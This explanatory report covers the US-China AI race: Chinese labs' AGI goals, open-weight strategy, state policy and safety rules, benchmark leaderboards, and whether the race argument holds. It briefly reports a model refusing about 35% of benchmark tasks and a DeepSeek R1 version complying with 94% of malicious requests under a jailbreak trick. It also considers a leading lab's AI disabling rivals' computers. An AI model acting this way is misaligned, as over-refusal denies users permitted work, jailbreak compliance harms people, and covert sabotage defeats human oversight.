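By 2026 Liang had a more definite route in mind. In May DeepSeek raised 50 billion yuan (about $7 billion) in its first outside funding round, and Liang put in 40% of the money himself. A transcript of his meeting with investors leaked, and The Low Down, a newsletter on Asia's digital economy, translated parts of it. Liang has not confirmed that it is genuine. In the transcript, he says the fastest route to AGI is to make each new model useful first of all to DeepSeek, because a model that speeds up the company's research will help it build the next one sooner. He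 says current systems lack the ability to keep learning, and admits that nobody has found a method that works. He expects AGI to arrive gradually, though progress could accelerate as AI does more of the research.

This is recursive self-improvement, and Altman and Zuckerberg describe it similarly. Liang cares less about consumers than they do. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* concludes from the leak that most of DeepSeek's income comes from businesses that pay to use its models over the internet. Liang hoped to earn a few hundred million dollars from them in 2026. In 2025 the company considered closing its consumer products, but kept them partly because their users were loyal.

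Alibaba was already a large online shopping and cloud computing company when it began pursuing AGI. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI the company's "primary objective" in February 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported. Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* translates in full a speech he gave that September, which described three stages on the path from AGI to superintelligence. AI first learns from human writing, then uses tools to carry out tasks that people set, which Wu thought it had begun to do. Finally, it learns directly from raw data about the physical world, builds its own training systems and improves its own design until it surpasses people. He expects AGI to free people from 80% of routine work and superintelligence to solve problems in medicine, energy and materials.

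The newsletter essay *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou* (2025) describes the speech as the first time a major Chinese technology company seriously preached superintelligence. But Wu was speaking at Alibaba's cloud conference, and every stage of development he predicted requires more of the computing power that the company rents out. He predicted that perhaps five or six cloud platforms in the world could meet the demand, and he restated a plan to spend 380 billion yuan (about $52 billion) on AI infrastructure over three years. He was optimistic about people working alongside superintelligent machines but did not explain how people would control them.

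Moonshot AI and Zhipu (now Z.ai) also name AGI as their goal. Moonshot, which Yang Zhilin founded in Beijing, sells subscriptions to its Kimi chatbot and access to the models behind it. Zhipu grew out of Tsinghua University. According to its listing prospectus, more than four-fifths of its 2024 revenue came from installing models on customers' own systems. It lost several times its revenue that year.

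### Why Chinese firms publish weights, and why some have stopped

Liang saw the shortage of advanced chips as DeepSeek's main obstacle. In 2024 he estimated that the best Chinese labs needed about four times as much compute as the best foreign ones to get the same result, because their training methods and their use of data were each half as efficient. Publishing a model's weights reduces the number of chips a developer needs to serve users, because people who download the model run it on hardware they own or rent. Some of them also improve the model and publish what they learn.

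Chinese labs have also gained users abroad through open models. Thorbecke's *Why China can't quit 'open' AI* notes that Alibaba's Qwen family accounts for more than half of the world's open-model downloads, and that the American coding startup Cursor built one of its models partly on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. It also cites an investor at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, who estimated that among companies that pitch to the firm and use open models, about 80% use Chinese ones. Jordamøn's *The open-source runway* (2026) gives the figure as 80% of all American startups, a much larger claim.

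Liang sees open release partly as a way to attract and keep researchers. He thinks DeepSeek's lasting advantage is its staff, who take pride in seeing others build on their work. Everyone on the team behind its V2 model had trained only in China.

The state also encourages openness, but mostly with words. Party newspapers have begun to use "open source" as a metaphor for China's whole model of development. The five-year plan that began in 2026 calls for promoting open-source systems, but ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* points out that this line has no connection to AI and that no funding for open-source work has appeared.

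The shortage of money has pushed some firms toward closed models. In his September 2025 speech, Wu said Qwen would become the "Android" of the AI era, open for anyone to build on. On the same day Alibaba launched Qwen3-Max, which Jordamøn identifies as its first major model without open weights. In March 2026 Qwen's technical lead, Junyang Lin, and three other key members of the team resigned as Alibaba reorganized to bring its models to market faster, according to LeMagIT's *Alibaba change de stratégie IA et perd les têtes pensantes de Qwen*. Within about a month Alibaba released three more closed models in three days, and Z.ai announced a closed model, GLM-5-Turbo. ChinaTalk attributes the shift to these companies needing income and being unable to raise as much money as their American rivals. It estimates that Gulf investors have put about $100 million into Zhipu and its rival MiniMax,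 and about $15 billion into Anthropic and OpenAI.

Alibaba has since wavered on publishing its models' weights. In August it released Qwen3.8-Max and promised to publish the weights the following week, according to Zhang's *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models* (2026) in the state-run Global Times. It also reportedly planned to take a share of the revenue that large commercial users earned from its next open model, according to TechNode's *Alibaba Reportedly Plans Revenue-Sharing Terms for Next Qwen Model* (2026). But in November it launched its new flagship without releasing the weights, according to Stan's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (2026).

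Some other labs have not followed. Moonshot released Kimi K3 as an open-weight model in July. Liang said in 2024 that DeepSeek would not go closed, and as of August 2026 it had released every model since R1 under a license that lets companies run the model on their own servers without paying. But he made that promise before he had outside investors, and he has since told them he wants both AGI research and a commercial business.

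### What the state has asked for

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published the plan that Musk used to argue further for changing OpenAI's course. It aimed for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. Its headline targets for 2030 were a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan and related industries worth more than 10 trillion. China may already have passed the first figure. Xi (2026), in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, put China's "core smart economy industries" at 1 trillion yuan or more, although officials may not be counting the same things as in 2017.

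The "AI Plus" program, which the State Council set out in August 2025, directs ministries and provinces to spread the use of AI through research, industry, consumer goods, public services, government and international cooperation. Its targets for uptake of AI agents and a new generation of smart devices are more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. It sets no comparable target for how capable China's best model should be. The Nation Thailand's *Xi unveils four-pillar global AI governance plan* relays a report that AI adoption in major Chinese industries had passed 80% by July 2026. Adoption isn't defined, so that figure could include both factories run by AI and offices where someone occasionally uses a chatbot.

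China makes a similar offer abroad. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang presented a nonbinding Global AI Governance Action Plan, which calls for shared infrastructure, open-source cooperation, common technical standards and help for developing countries, with a central role for the United Nations. China also proposed a world AI organization that month, according to Anadolu's *What to expect from China’s global AI conference*.

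On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement founding that organization, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The members include Russia, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes it as an attempt to shape the rules from outside the UN system, although the UN secretary-general attended the signing. Xinhua's summary of the agreement lists cooperation, governance and making AI beneficial, safe and fair, but mentions no power to inspect a lab or stop a model.

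In Shanghai the next day, Xi urged countries to encourage open source and insisted that AI must always remain under human control. He also promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and offered 30 countries a Chinese AI weather-warning system. Hindustan Times' *China’s Xi Touts Open-Source AI and Takes a Swipe at U.S. Dominance* describes his objection to "overstretching the national security concept" as an implicit criticism of American limits on chips and models.

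But Beijing has its own security worries. The Business Times' *Xi Jinping vows to make AI for all* reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had recently held early-stage talks with Alibaba and other companies about the risks of their most powerful models, and that limiting foreign access was one option. *Xi pitches open-source AI to BRICS as Beijing weighs curbs* (Stan, 2026) reported that Xi promoted a China-led open-source bloc at a September summit of the BRICS group of emerging economies while his government was still considering curbs. China could do both by giving the world good models and keeping the best ones at home. Countries that built on the open models would then depend on what Beijing decided to release next.

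### Is Beijing racing for AGI?

Jacob Helberg, then a member of a US congressional commission on China, told Reuters in November 2024 that China was racing towards AGI. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, have made a more detailed case that China is pursuing general AI by several routes, including brain-inspired systems and AI that learns through a body, and that counting only spending on large language models therefore misses much of the effort. The state-backed Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2020, is one of the institutions involved.

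The Communist Party's leaders have also used the term. After a meeting in April 2023, the Politburo called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The phrase is the standard Chinese translation of "artificial general intelligence", but it can also mean general-purpose AI, such as an ordinary chatbot, so the statement doesn't show which one the leaders want. In January 2026 Xi told ministers that AI was an "epoch-making technological transformation" and urged a "whole-of-nation" approach, according to TechRadar's *Xi Jinping pushes China's AI ambition but warns against idle capacity*. In the same speech he warned provincial governments against reckless spending and told them to adapt AI to local conditions, which doesn't fit well with a plan to reach AGI first at any cost.

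Selina Xu and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, argued in the New York Times in August 2025 that Silicon Valley had become fixated on AGI while China concentrated on putting existing AI to use. Spending figures partly support this view. Beijing has earmarked 2 trillion yuan (about $295 billion) over five years for a national network of data centers, according to the Business Times, while leading American companies planned to spend $725 billion in 2026 alone. This comparison exaggerates the gap in effort, because it sets a state program against private budgets and data centers cost less to build in China. How the Chinese state divides its money is more informative. According to ChinaTalk, it has invested hundreds of billions in chip hardware and has only begun to support the labs that train models.

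The way chips are divided among Chinese companies also doesn't look like a state drive for AGI. According to ChinaTalk's account of the leaked meeting, Huawei allocated DeepSeek 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips, fewer than it sold to bigger internet companies. Liang complained to his investors that far too many Chinese companies were building base models, which spread resources thin. A government that wanted AGI most would probably have pushed chips and researchers towards one or two labs by now. However, Huawei may have had commercial reasons for the allocation, and Liang reportedly said that his competitors needed Huawei's chips more because DeepSeek could get some "noncompliant" chips elsewhere.

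Liang also told investors that the government "won't give me a single cent". ChinaTalk advises against taking this literally, because the party can help or coerce a company in ways that don't appear in its accounts, and Liang had reason to assure investors that he would be careful with their money.

Several kinds of evidence that analysts often cite are consistent both with a race to AGI and with a state that mainly wants AI to be widely used. Domestic chips and new data centers would be useful for training an AGI and for running AI in hospitals. A turn to closed models could mean that Beijing sees them as strategic weapons, but Alibaba closed some of its models before the reported talks about curbs, and ChinaTalk's commercial explanation is enough to account for Alibaba's decision. An order to move scarce chips from industrial users to a frontier lab would be better evidence of a race, because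 Beijing would be giving up wide use for a more capable model. An official target for automated AI research, a merger of competing labs or secrecy around their best researchers' work would also suggest a race. If the state mainly wants wide use, it should keep spreading chips among many firms and judge officials by adoption, even when the leading labs ask for more chips.

On the public record so far, the state's main aim seems to be wide use of AI, though it also seems to want Chinese companies to be able to build AGI. The state could still have a secret program, and its priorities could change quickly if officials became convinced that the first country to reach AGI would gain a permanent advantage. Some prominent Chinese technologists doubt that it would. At the Shanghai conference, the investor Kai-Fu Lee questioned what he called Silicon Valley's "winner-take-all" approach and asked what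 the grand prize of AGI was supposed to be. DeepSeek will keep trying to build AGI whether or not that is the state's main aim.

### Safety rules and the limits of what outsiders can see

China has had binding rules for generative AI since August 2023. A company that offers the public a service capable of influencing public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In 2024 a national standards committee specified the tests for that assessment. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90% of the model's answers to a sample of them must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer.

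Most of the 31 risks concern content, such as threats to state power, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of privacy. A chatbot that avoids forbidden political subjects could pass and still help a skilled user attack a computer network. The authorities have started to address more extreme dangers in the AI Safety Governance Framework, whose second version (September 2025) discusses the loss of human control and the misuse of knowledge about biological and chemical weapons. But the framework is guidance, and it sets no capability level at which a developer has to stop.

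Chinese companies have also made voluntary safety commitments. Zhipu signed the international ones that came out of the Seoul AI summit in 2024, and in December of that year 17 Chinese firms, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a domestic set. In summer 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, gave DeepSeek and Zhipu each an F for safety overall. It noted that self-regulation and public disclosure are less common in Chinese corporate culture, partly because China already regulates AI by law, so the low grades may partly reflect limited disclosure rather than bad practice.

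In a September 2025 paper in *Nature*, DeepSeek's researchers rated the safety of R1 on its own as moderate, comparable to that of OpenAI's GPT-4o. They rated it higher when the company's separate filtering system was running, but someone who downloads the weights gets the model without that filter.

Outsiders can see which services the regulator has registered, but not the assessments that companies submitted or what they had to fix. The leaked investor meeting gives a rare view of private priorities. ChinaTalk found that the dangers of AGI never came up in its four hours, though this is weak evidence about the lab's daily work because investors ask mostly about chips and revenue. The larger gap is in the 2023 rules, which exempt systems that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public. Liang wants each DeepSeek model to help build its successor before he worries about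 whether anyone else finds it useful, and a model kept inside the company for that purpose would be exempt.

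## Who is ahead, and how long does a lead last?

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, both released in November 2026, lead two of the best-known general rankings of AI models. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is close behind. In June, the research nonprofit Epoch AI found that the best Chinese models were about half a year behind the best American ones. These positions depend on the test, and most leads have lasted only weeks.

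### Two ways to rank a model

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes an Intelligence Index. The fifth version, which it introduced on 27 October (Artificial Analysis, 2026), scores models by a weighted average of nine tests. Office work, coding, science and general knowledge each count for a quarter. In the coding test with the most weight, a model changes real open-source software and passes if a maintainer would accept the change. Tests with private questions or answers make up 60% of the index, so developers can't easily train on them.

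Epoch AI builds its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from more than 50 tests, fitting an S-shaped curve to each test's results. In simplified form, the expected score of a model with ability C on a test of difficulty D is 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D))), where a measures how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. Because many models share some tests, Epoch can compare two models that took few of the same tests, including models released years apart. Epoch chose the scale arbitrarily, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

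Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led the ECI in September with 166, ahead of Fable 5.1 with 164. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that those two models have since taken the top two places.

The table sets the Intelligence Index beside the ECI scores from June, which cover all nine developers. It also includes scores from Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The Arena scores come from IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026).

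| Developer | Intelligence Index, Oct.–Nov. 2026 | ECI, June 2026 | Arena, late Nov. 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 65 (Fable 5.2) | 161.0 (Fable 5) | 1507 (Opus 5.5) |
| OpenAI | 62 (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 161.3 (GPT-5.5 Pro) | Outside the top ten |
| Google DeepMind | 60 (Gemini 4 Carbon) | 155.1 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 1527 (Gemini 4 Carbon) |
| Meta | 50 (Muse Wonder) | 154.6 (Muse Spark) | 1512 (Muse Wonder) |
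| xAI | – | 148.9 (Grok 4.3 Beta) | Outside the top ten |
| Alibaba | – | 153.2 (Qwen3.7-Max) | 1484 (Qwen 3.8 Max) |
| Z.ai | 32 (GLM-5.3) | 152.7 (GLM-5.2) | Outside the top ten |
| Moonshot | 46 (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 151.4 (Kimi K2.6) | 1488 (Kimi K3) |
| DeepSeek | 32 (V4.1 Flash) | 149.7 (V4 Pro) | Outside the top ten |

OpenAI is second on the Intelligence Index but has no model in Arena's top ten. Arena measures what people prefer, and a model can solve hard problems and still be unpleasant to use. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Zvi says GPT-6.2 Astra is very intelligent but very unwise, because it often misjudges what its user wants.

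Changing the tests can also create a gap between two models that haven't changed. On 9 September, the Artificial Analysis index had GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 tied at 53. On the new version, Astra scored 57 and Fable 5.1 scored 49. Artificial Analysis has good reasons to replace tests, since models eventually get nearly everything right on the old ones, but its choice of replacements partly decides who leads.

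The amount of computing a model may use on each question matters even more. Opus 5.5 scores 35 at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, which costs ten times as much per task. Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by three points at its maximum setting, but Zvi notes that the two tie at 62 when Fable runs one step lower.

### Models that the rankings miss

A ranking of models on sale leaves out models that a lab keeps for itself or for selected customers. Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, without some of the safeguards against misuse. Only approved organizations can use it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. OpenAI restricts GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers, and the model found 81 previously unknown serious flaws in the Firefox browser during testing, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s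 Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Google at first offered Gemini 4 Carbon only to people who defend computer networks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026).

Safeguards can also lower the score of a model that is on sale. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks and handed work to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*. Its score therefore reflected both models' abilities and Anthropic's caution about biology and cybersecurity. An unreleased model may be months ahead of anything in the table, and that lead may well differ from lab to lab.

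### Leads last weeks for models and months for companies

GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for 352 days from March 2023. Epoch AI counted 17 successive leaders after it, between February 2024 and June 2026. Their median time in first place was about seven weeks, and the longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

This count understates how long a company stays ahead, because a lab that replaces its own best model ends that model's lead without losing first place. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days before o1 replaced it, and the company stayed ahead for more than six months from September 2024. Epoch also counts any increase in the estimated score as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error.

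Small leads can disappear when scores are recalculated. In June, ProPakistani reported that Fable 5 had passed GPT-5.5 Pro on the ECI by one point. Epoch recalculates old scores as new results arrive, and in its later table GPT-5.5 Pro is ahead by 0.3 points. Which model led made little difference to customers for part of June, because Anthropic had suspended access to Fable 5 after a US government directive.

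The lead has changed repeatedly since June. On the ECI, GPT-6 Astra was first in September, but a newer model had overtaken it by late November, roughly ten weeks later. On Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, Fable 5 was first on 9 June, nearly five points ahead of any other lab's best model. Opus 5 was first in July, according to *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price*. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place in September, and Opus 5.5 was first in late October. Gemini 4 Carbon then led for at most three weeks. Fable 5.2 had replaced it by 17 November, according to *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

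All of those leading models came from Anthropic except GPT-6 Astra, which tied for first, and Gemini 4 Carbon. Anthropic was first or tied for first at each of these readings from June to late October, a much longer lead than seven weeks. But this lead was on one index, and OpenAI was ahead on the other for part of the same period.

### How far behind is China?

On the ECI, China's best model in the June data was about six months behind the United States. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max came out on 19 May 2026 and scored 153.2, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 153.4 on 18 November 2025. The gap can also be estimated from GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored eight points higher than Qwen3.7-Max. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate an eight-point gain takes about seven months. Both estimates are rough, since Epoch's uncertainty range for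 Qwen3.7-Max alone runs from 151 to 160.

Epoch's own estimate of the lag between open and closed models in 2026 is shorter, at about four months. It doesn't measure the gap between countries, since Alibaba's best model in June was closed and some American companies publish weights. The result also depends on which models are compared. Kimi K2.6 was five months behind Gemini 3 Pro, and GLM-5.2 was seven months behind it.

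The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, puts the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months. This measurement is narrower than the ECI. It helps estimate when a dangerous hacking ability will spread, but it can't show how far behind a country is overall, because a model can be good at finding software flaws and weak at biology or office work.

The US government has reported a gap in performance rather than time. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 tests. The best American model won nearly all of them, and its advantage was largest in software engineering and cyber tasks. The center belongs to a government that wants American models to win, but the ECI also shows American models ahead. The center's results are now more than a year old,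 and DeepSeek has replaced all three models.

A six-month lag means that China's best released model matches what the best American models could do six months earlier. China would not necessarily catch up in six months, because the American labs keep improving their models.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot's Kimi K3, whose weights the company released in July, can seem close to the frontier or far from it. At the end of November it was still the highest-placed Chinese model in Arena's overall ranking, in 22nd place with 1,488 points after about 45,000 votes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had 1,527. Under the chess-style formula for such ratings, a 39-point gap means people should prefer Google's model about 56% of the time, a difference many users would barely notice.

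The gap was much larger on harder tests. When Artificial Analysis introduced its new index in October, no model with published weights scored above 32, while Opus 5.5 scored 58 and Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's small models, scored 36. If Kimi K3 was among those tested, it was at least 26 points behind Opus 5.5.

Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored higher, with 46 points, though Moonshot had not released its weights by then. The model's results were very uneven. It had the best score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, with 67%, but on a test of scientific research tasks it scored 34%, compared with 63% for GPT-6 Astra. In office work, Artificial Analysis rated it at 1,856 and Opus 5.5 at 1,866, a difference well within the margin of error.

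Artificial Analysis dropped that office test and two others from the index in October. The change of tests widened the best closed model's lead over the best open one from three points to twelve, counting Kimi K3.1 Pro as open. Both figures are valid, since Moonshot has nearly caught up on some kinds of work that businesses pay for but remains far behind on the research tasks that matter most to anyone who expects AI to improve itself.

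### Compute, money and users

More compute has not guaranteed a better model. Epoch speculatively estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 calculations to train Grok 4, over seven times the 6.6 × 10^25 or so that OpenAI used for GPT-5, which came out a month later. Yet Grok 4 scored 147 on the ECI and GPT-5 scored 150. In April 2026, DeepSeek's V4 Pro nearly matched GPT-5 with about a seventh of its training compute, by a somewhat firmer estimate. DeepSeek had eight more months of published research to learn from, so it may not have been able to do the same in August 2025. These estimates also leave out the experiments done before a training run, where a rich lab may have its largest advantage.

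Alphabet and Meta lead by revenue, with about $400 billion and $200 billion in 2025, mostly from advertising. DeepSeek's revenue is tiny by comparison. Revenue is a poor guide to how good a company's models are, but Alphabet and Meta have enough of it to fall behind for a year and try again.

OpenAI's strongest claim to the lead has been its number of users. In October 2025 Altman said 800 million people used ChatGPT every week, and Google reported 650 million monthly users for its Gemini app the same month. Alibaba comes first in downloads of open models. A download may lead to a product with millions of users or to nothing, so downloads can't be compared directly with ChatGPT's users.

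Customers also care about price. In October GPT-6.1 Sol came within four points of Opus 5.5 on the Intelligence Index at about an eighth of the cost per task. A company processing a million documents may get more from the cheaper model, even though Opus 5.5 leads the ranking.

### Would self-improvement make a lead last?

Altman, Zuckerberg and Liang all expect AI to do more of the research that improves AI. Faster research alone does not ensure that the first lab to automate its research will pull away for good, though many people conclude that it will.

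Suppose a lab's rate of progress depends only on how capable its own AI is, so that dC/dt = f(C), where C is capability and f rises with it. A rival that follows the same equation six months behind will stay six months behind, however fast progress becomes, but the gap in capability will grow. At the current pace, a six-month lead is a gap of about seven ECI points. If AI doubled the pace for both labs, the same lead would be a gap of about fourteen.

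The lead gets longer only if the leader has an advantage that the follower can't later reproduce, such as a larger share of the world's chips. It gets shorter if the follower can copy the leader's methods, hire its staff or train on the outputs of its models. But even a constant lead could be dangerous. If progress became fast enough, six months might separate a useful research assistant from a system that could disable a rival's computers, and the leader might use that system to stop the follower from catching up.

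There is some evidence that leaders are gaining such an advantage. They now withhold some models from the public, and a lab can use its best model for research before any rival sees it. Epoch AI also finds that the top ECI score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024.

But that acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and rivals soon copied the method. OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, and DeepSeek followed with R1 four months later. Since then the top score has risen in a roughly straight line, with no sign yet that AI research tools are steadily increasing the pace. The ECI's units are arbitrary, though, so a straight line in points could hide faster growth in research ability.

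Google's results in the autumn fit less well with the idea that leaders are already pulling away. On 27 October, its best model scored 50 on the Intelligence Index, eight points behind Anthropic's. Gemini 4 Carbon then scored 59 and took first place. Google has money and chips that few other companies can match, so its recovery doesn't prove that a smaller lab could do the same.

The record so far is also a poor test of what happens after research is automated, because people have still done much of the work. Hong gave six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from Epoch's research organization, and none met its standard for an employee. There would be better evidence of a lasting lead if one lab's advantage grew over several releases, on more than one index, while its rivals had similar amounts of compute.

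## Why does the United States fear Chinese AGI dominance, and does the argument hold?

American officials and some AI executives fear that the first country to build AGI could dominate all the others, and that this country might be China. Many of them conclude that the United States can't afford to slow down. The full argument has five steps:

1. AGI, or the superintelligence that might soon follow it, would give a country a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals.
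2. The first country to get there would keep its lead.
3. China is close behind and is trying to get there first.
4. Chinese dominance would be worse than American dominance.
5. The United States therefore must not slow down.

The argument's easiest claim to defend is that Chinese dominance would be worse, and the hardest is its conclusion, because a country with a lead can use part of it to slow down. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote the best-known version of the argument, thought the United States might have to do this.

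### From an essay to government policy

Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published his essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he wrote that countries with superintelligence would "wield complete dominance" over those without it.

In October 2024 Amodei called on democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", a phrase that Katzke and Futerman (2024) quote in *The Manhattan Trap*, their critique of racing. His June 2026 essay still proposed a democratic coalition that denies chips to its adversaries. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* called it "Cold War logic in AI clothing".

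A month after Amodei's first essay, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, did not include such a program, but it did adopt the goal of beating China. It promised to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*).

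Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent sounded more alarmed about Chinese AI over the summer of 2026. In May he said China was "trailing substantially", according to IANS's *China trails US in AI race, says Bessent*. In June he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI, according to Seth (2026), *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*. On 8 September he said, "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this." He concluded, "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause," according to NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*. The Straits Times' *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race* noted that he seemed to be addressing Americans who object to data centers near their homes, so his change of tone may reflect his audience as much as Chinese progress.

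Trump made the same case that month when he phoned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who was on stage at a conference and put him on speakerphone. According to The Indian Express, Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins" and called fears of an AI takeover a hoax.

### Would superintelligence be decisive?

Aschenbrenner's main example is the Gulf War of 1991. The American-led coalition had about as many troops and tanks as Iraq, or fewer, but its technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The ground war lasted 100 hours. By his figures, 292 coalition soldiers and between 20,000 and 50,000 Iraqis died, and the coalition lost 31 tanks while Iraq lost more than 3,000.

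Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten years of progress per calendar year, a lead of two or three years would match the coalition's advantage over Iraq in the Gulf War. But a six-month lead would equal only about five years of ordinary progress, which seldom decides a war by itself. A lead of a few months would be enough only if progress were several times faster still, or if the leader had a weapon nobody could counter. Aschenbrenner suggests that superhuman hacking might shut down an opponent's forces.

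Iraq also lacked nuclear weapons, which China has. Katzke and Futerman point out that superintelligence would be decisive only if it could stop a nuclear power from retaliating. Aschenbrenner thinks it could, by using better sensors to find submarines, tiny drones to sabotage missiles, and robot factories to build thousands of interceptors for each missile. But according to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon thinks that countermeasures could defeat such methods, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures.

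Nobody can test either claim yet. But a government would have to be almost certain of success before it struck, since a few surviving missiles could destroy several of its cities. Even a false belief that one side could strike safely would be dangerous, because it might make the other side quick to fire in a crisis.

Factories and electricity would matter too, and China is strong in both. Aschenbrenner himself notes that in a decade China built roughly as much new electricity capacity as the United States has in total. A country slightly behind in research could make up for it by building weapons faster. Katzke and Futerman add that AGI, as opposed to superintelligence, might strengthen a country mainly by spreading through its economy. In that case, China's push for wide use of AI could matter more than which country's lab built AGI first.

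### Would the first country keep its lead?

Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that security at American labs was so poor that China could easily steal their methods or the weights of a finished model. He wrote that some of the key methods could be explained in a one-hour call. He wanted the government to help secure the labs. If they remain insecure, every American advance also helps China, and the United States won't keep its lead.

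Katzke and Futerman see a dilemma. If Chinese spying on an American project works, China keeps pace, and if it fails, China has more reason to attack the project. Even without spying, a rival that progresses at the same rate reaches the same level some months later, so the leader would have to use its lead to stop everyone else from getting there, possibly by force.

Anthropic wants the United States to stay ahead but expects a continuing contest rather than a single victory. Its *2028* (2026) warns that the word "race" can give the false impression of a finish line after which one side has won for good. A continuing contest is more plausible, but it also weakens the case against slowing down, because a country can recover from a delay.

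### Is China trying to win?

China's best models were about half a year behind in June 2026, so it is fair to call China "close". It is less clear whether China is trying to reach AGI first. Its leading companies say they want to build AGI, while the state has so far put more effort into getting AI widely used.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, calls the race a dangerous fiction and concludes that the story of a China racing to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues, who quote him, think some of these actors believe the story and others may be exaggerating the threat. They note that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which know more about AI than the public does and would profit from policies meant to beat China. They also don't yet see the secrecy and technology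 controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They worry most that China may start racing because it thinks the United States already is.

People with a financial interest in a threat can still be right about it, and a secret Chinese program might leave little public evidence. Aschenbrenner's own claim was also more careful than many later versions. He predicted that the Communist Party would make an extraordinary effort once it recognized the importance of AGI, not that it was already racing. He expected automated programming, soaring AI revenue and giant data centers to bring about that recognition. Much of this has since happened, but as far as outsiders can tell, Beijing still hasn't made AGI its top priority.

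American talk of dominance could prompt China to start racing. Victor Gao, the vice-president of a Chinese think tank, said China "will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance", according to NDTV Profit. Gao doesn't set Chinese policy, but critics of the race expect this reaction. The possibility that China will start racing is a good reason to secure American labs and watch Chinese data centers, but neither measure requires the United States to develop AI as fast as it can.

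### Would Chinese dominance be worse?

Dictators have always needed people to carry out surveillance, arrests and shootings, and those people sometimes refuse. Aschenbrenner fears that obedient robots and constant surveillance would end this dependence, so a dictatorship could last forever. Anthropic makes the same argument and points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already use facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications to control ethnic minorities.

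Anthropic also argues that Chinese labs are less careful. It reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. It cites a US government test in which a version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic competes with these labs, but the test results came from a government agency.

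Katzke and Futerman reply that an American victory could also end democracy. Whoever controlled the system, whether a company, a project leader or a security agency, would have the same overwhelming advantage over other Americans, which would make a coup much easier. Amodei takes this danger seriously, so he wants legal limits on how the government uses AI at home.

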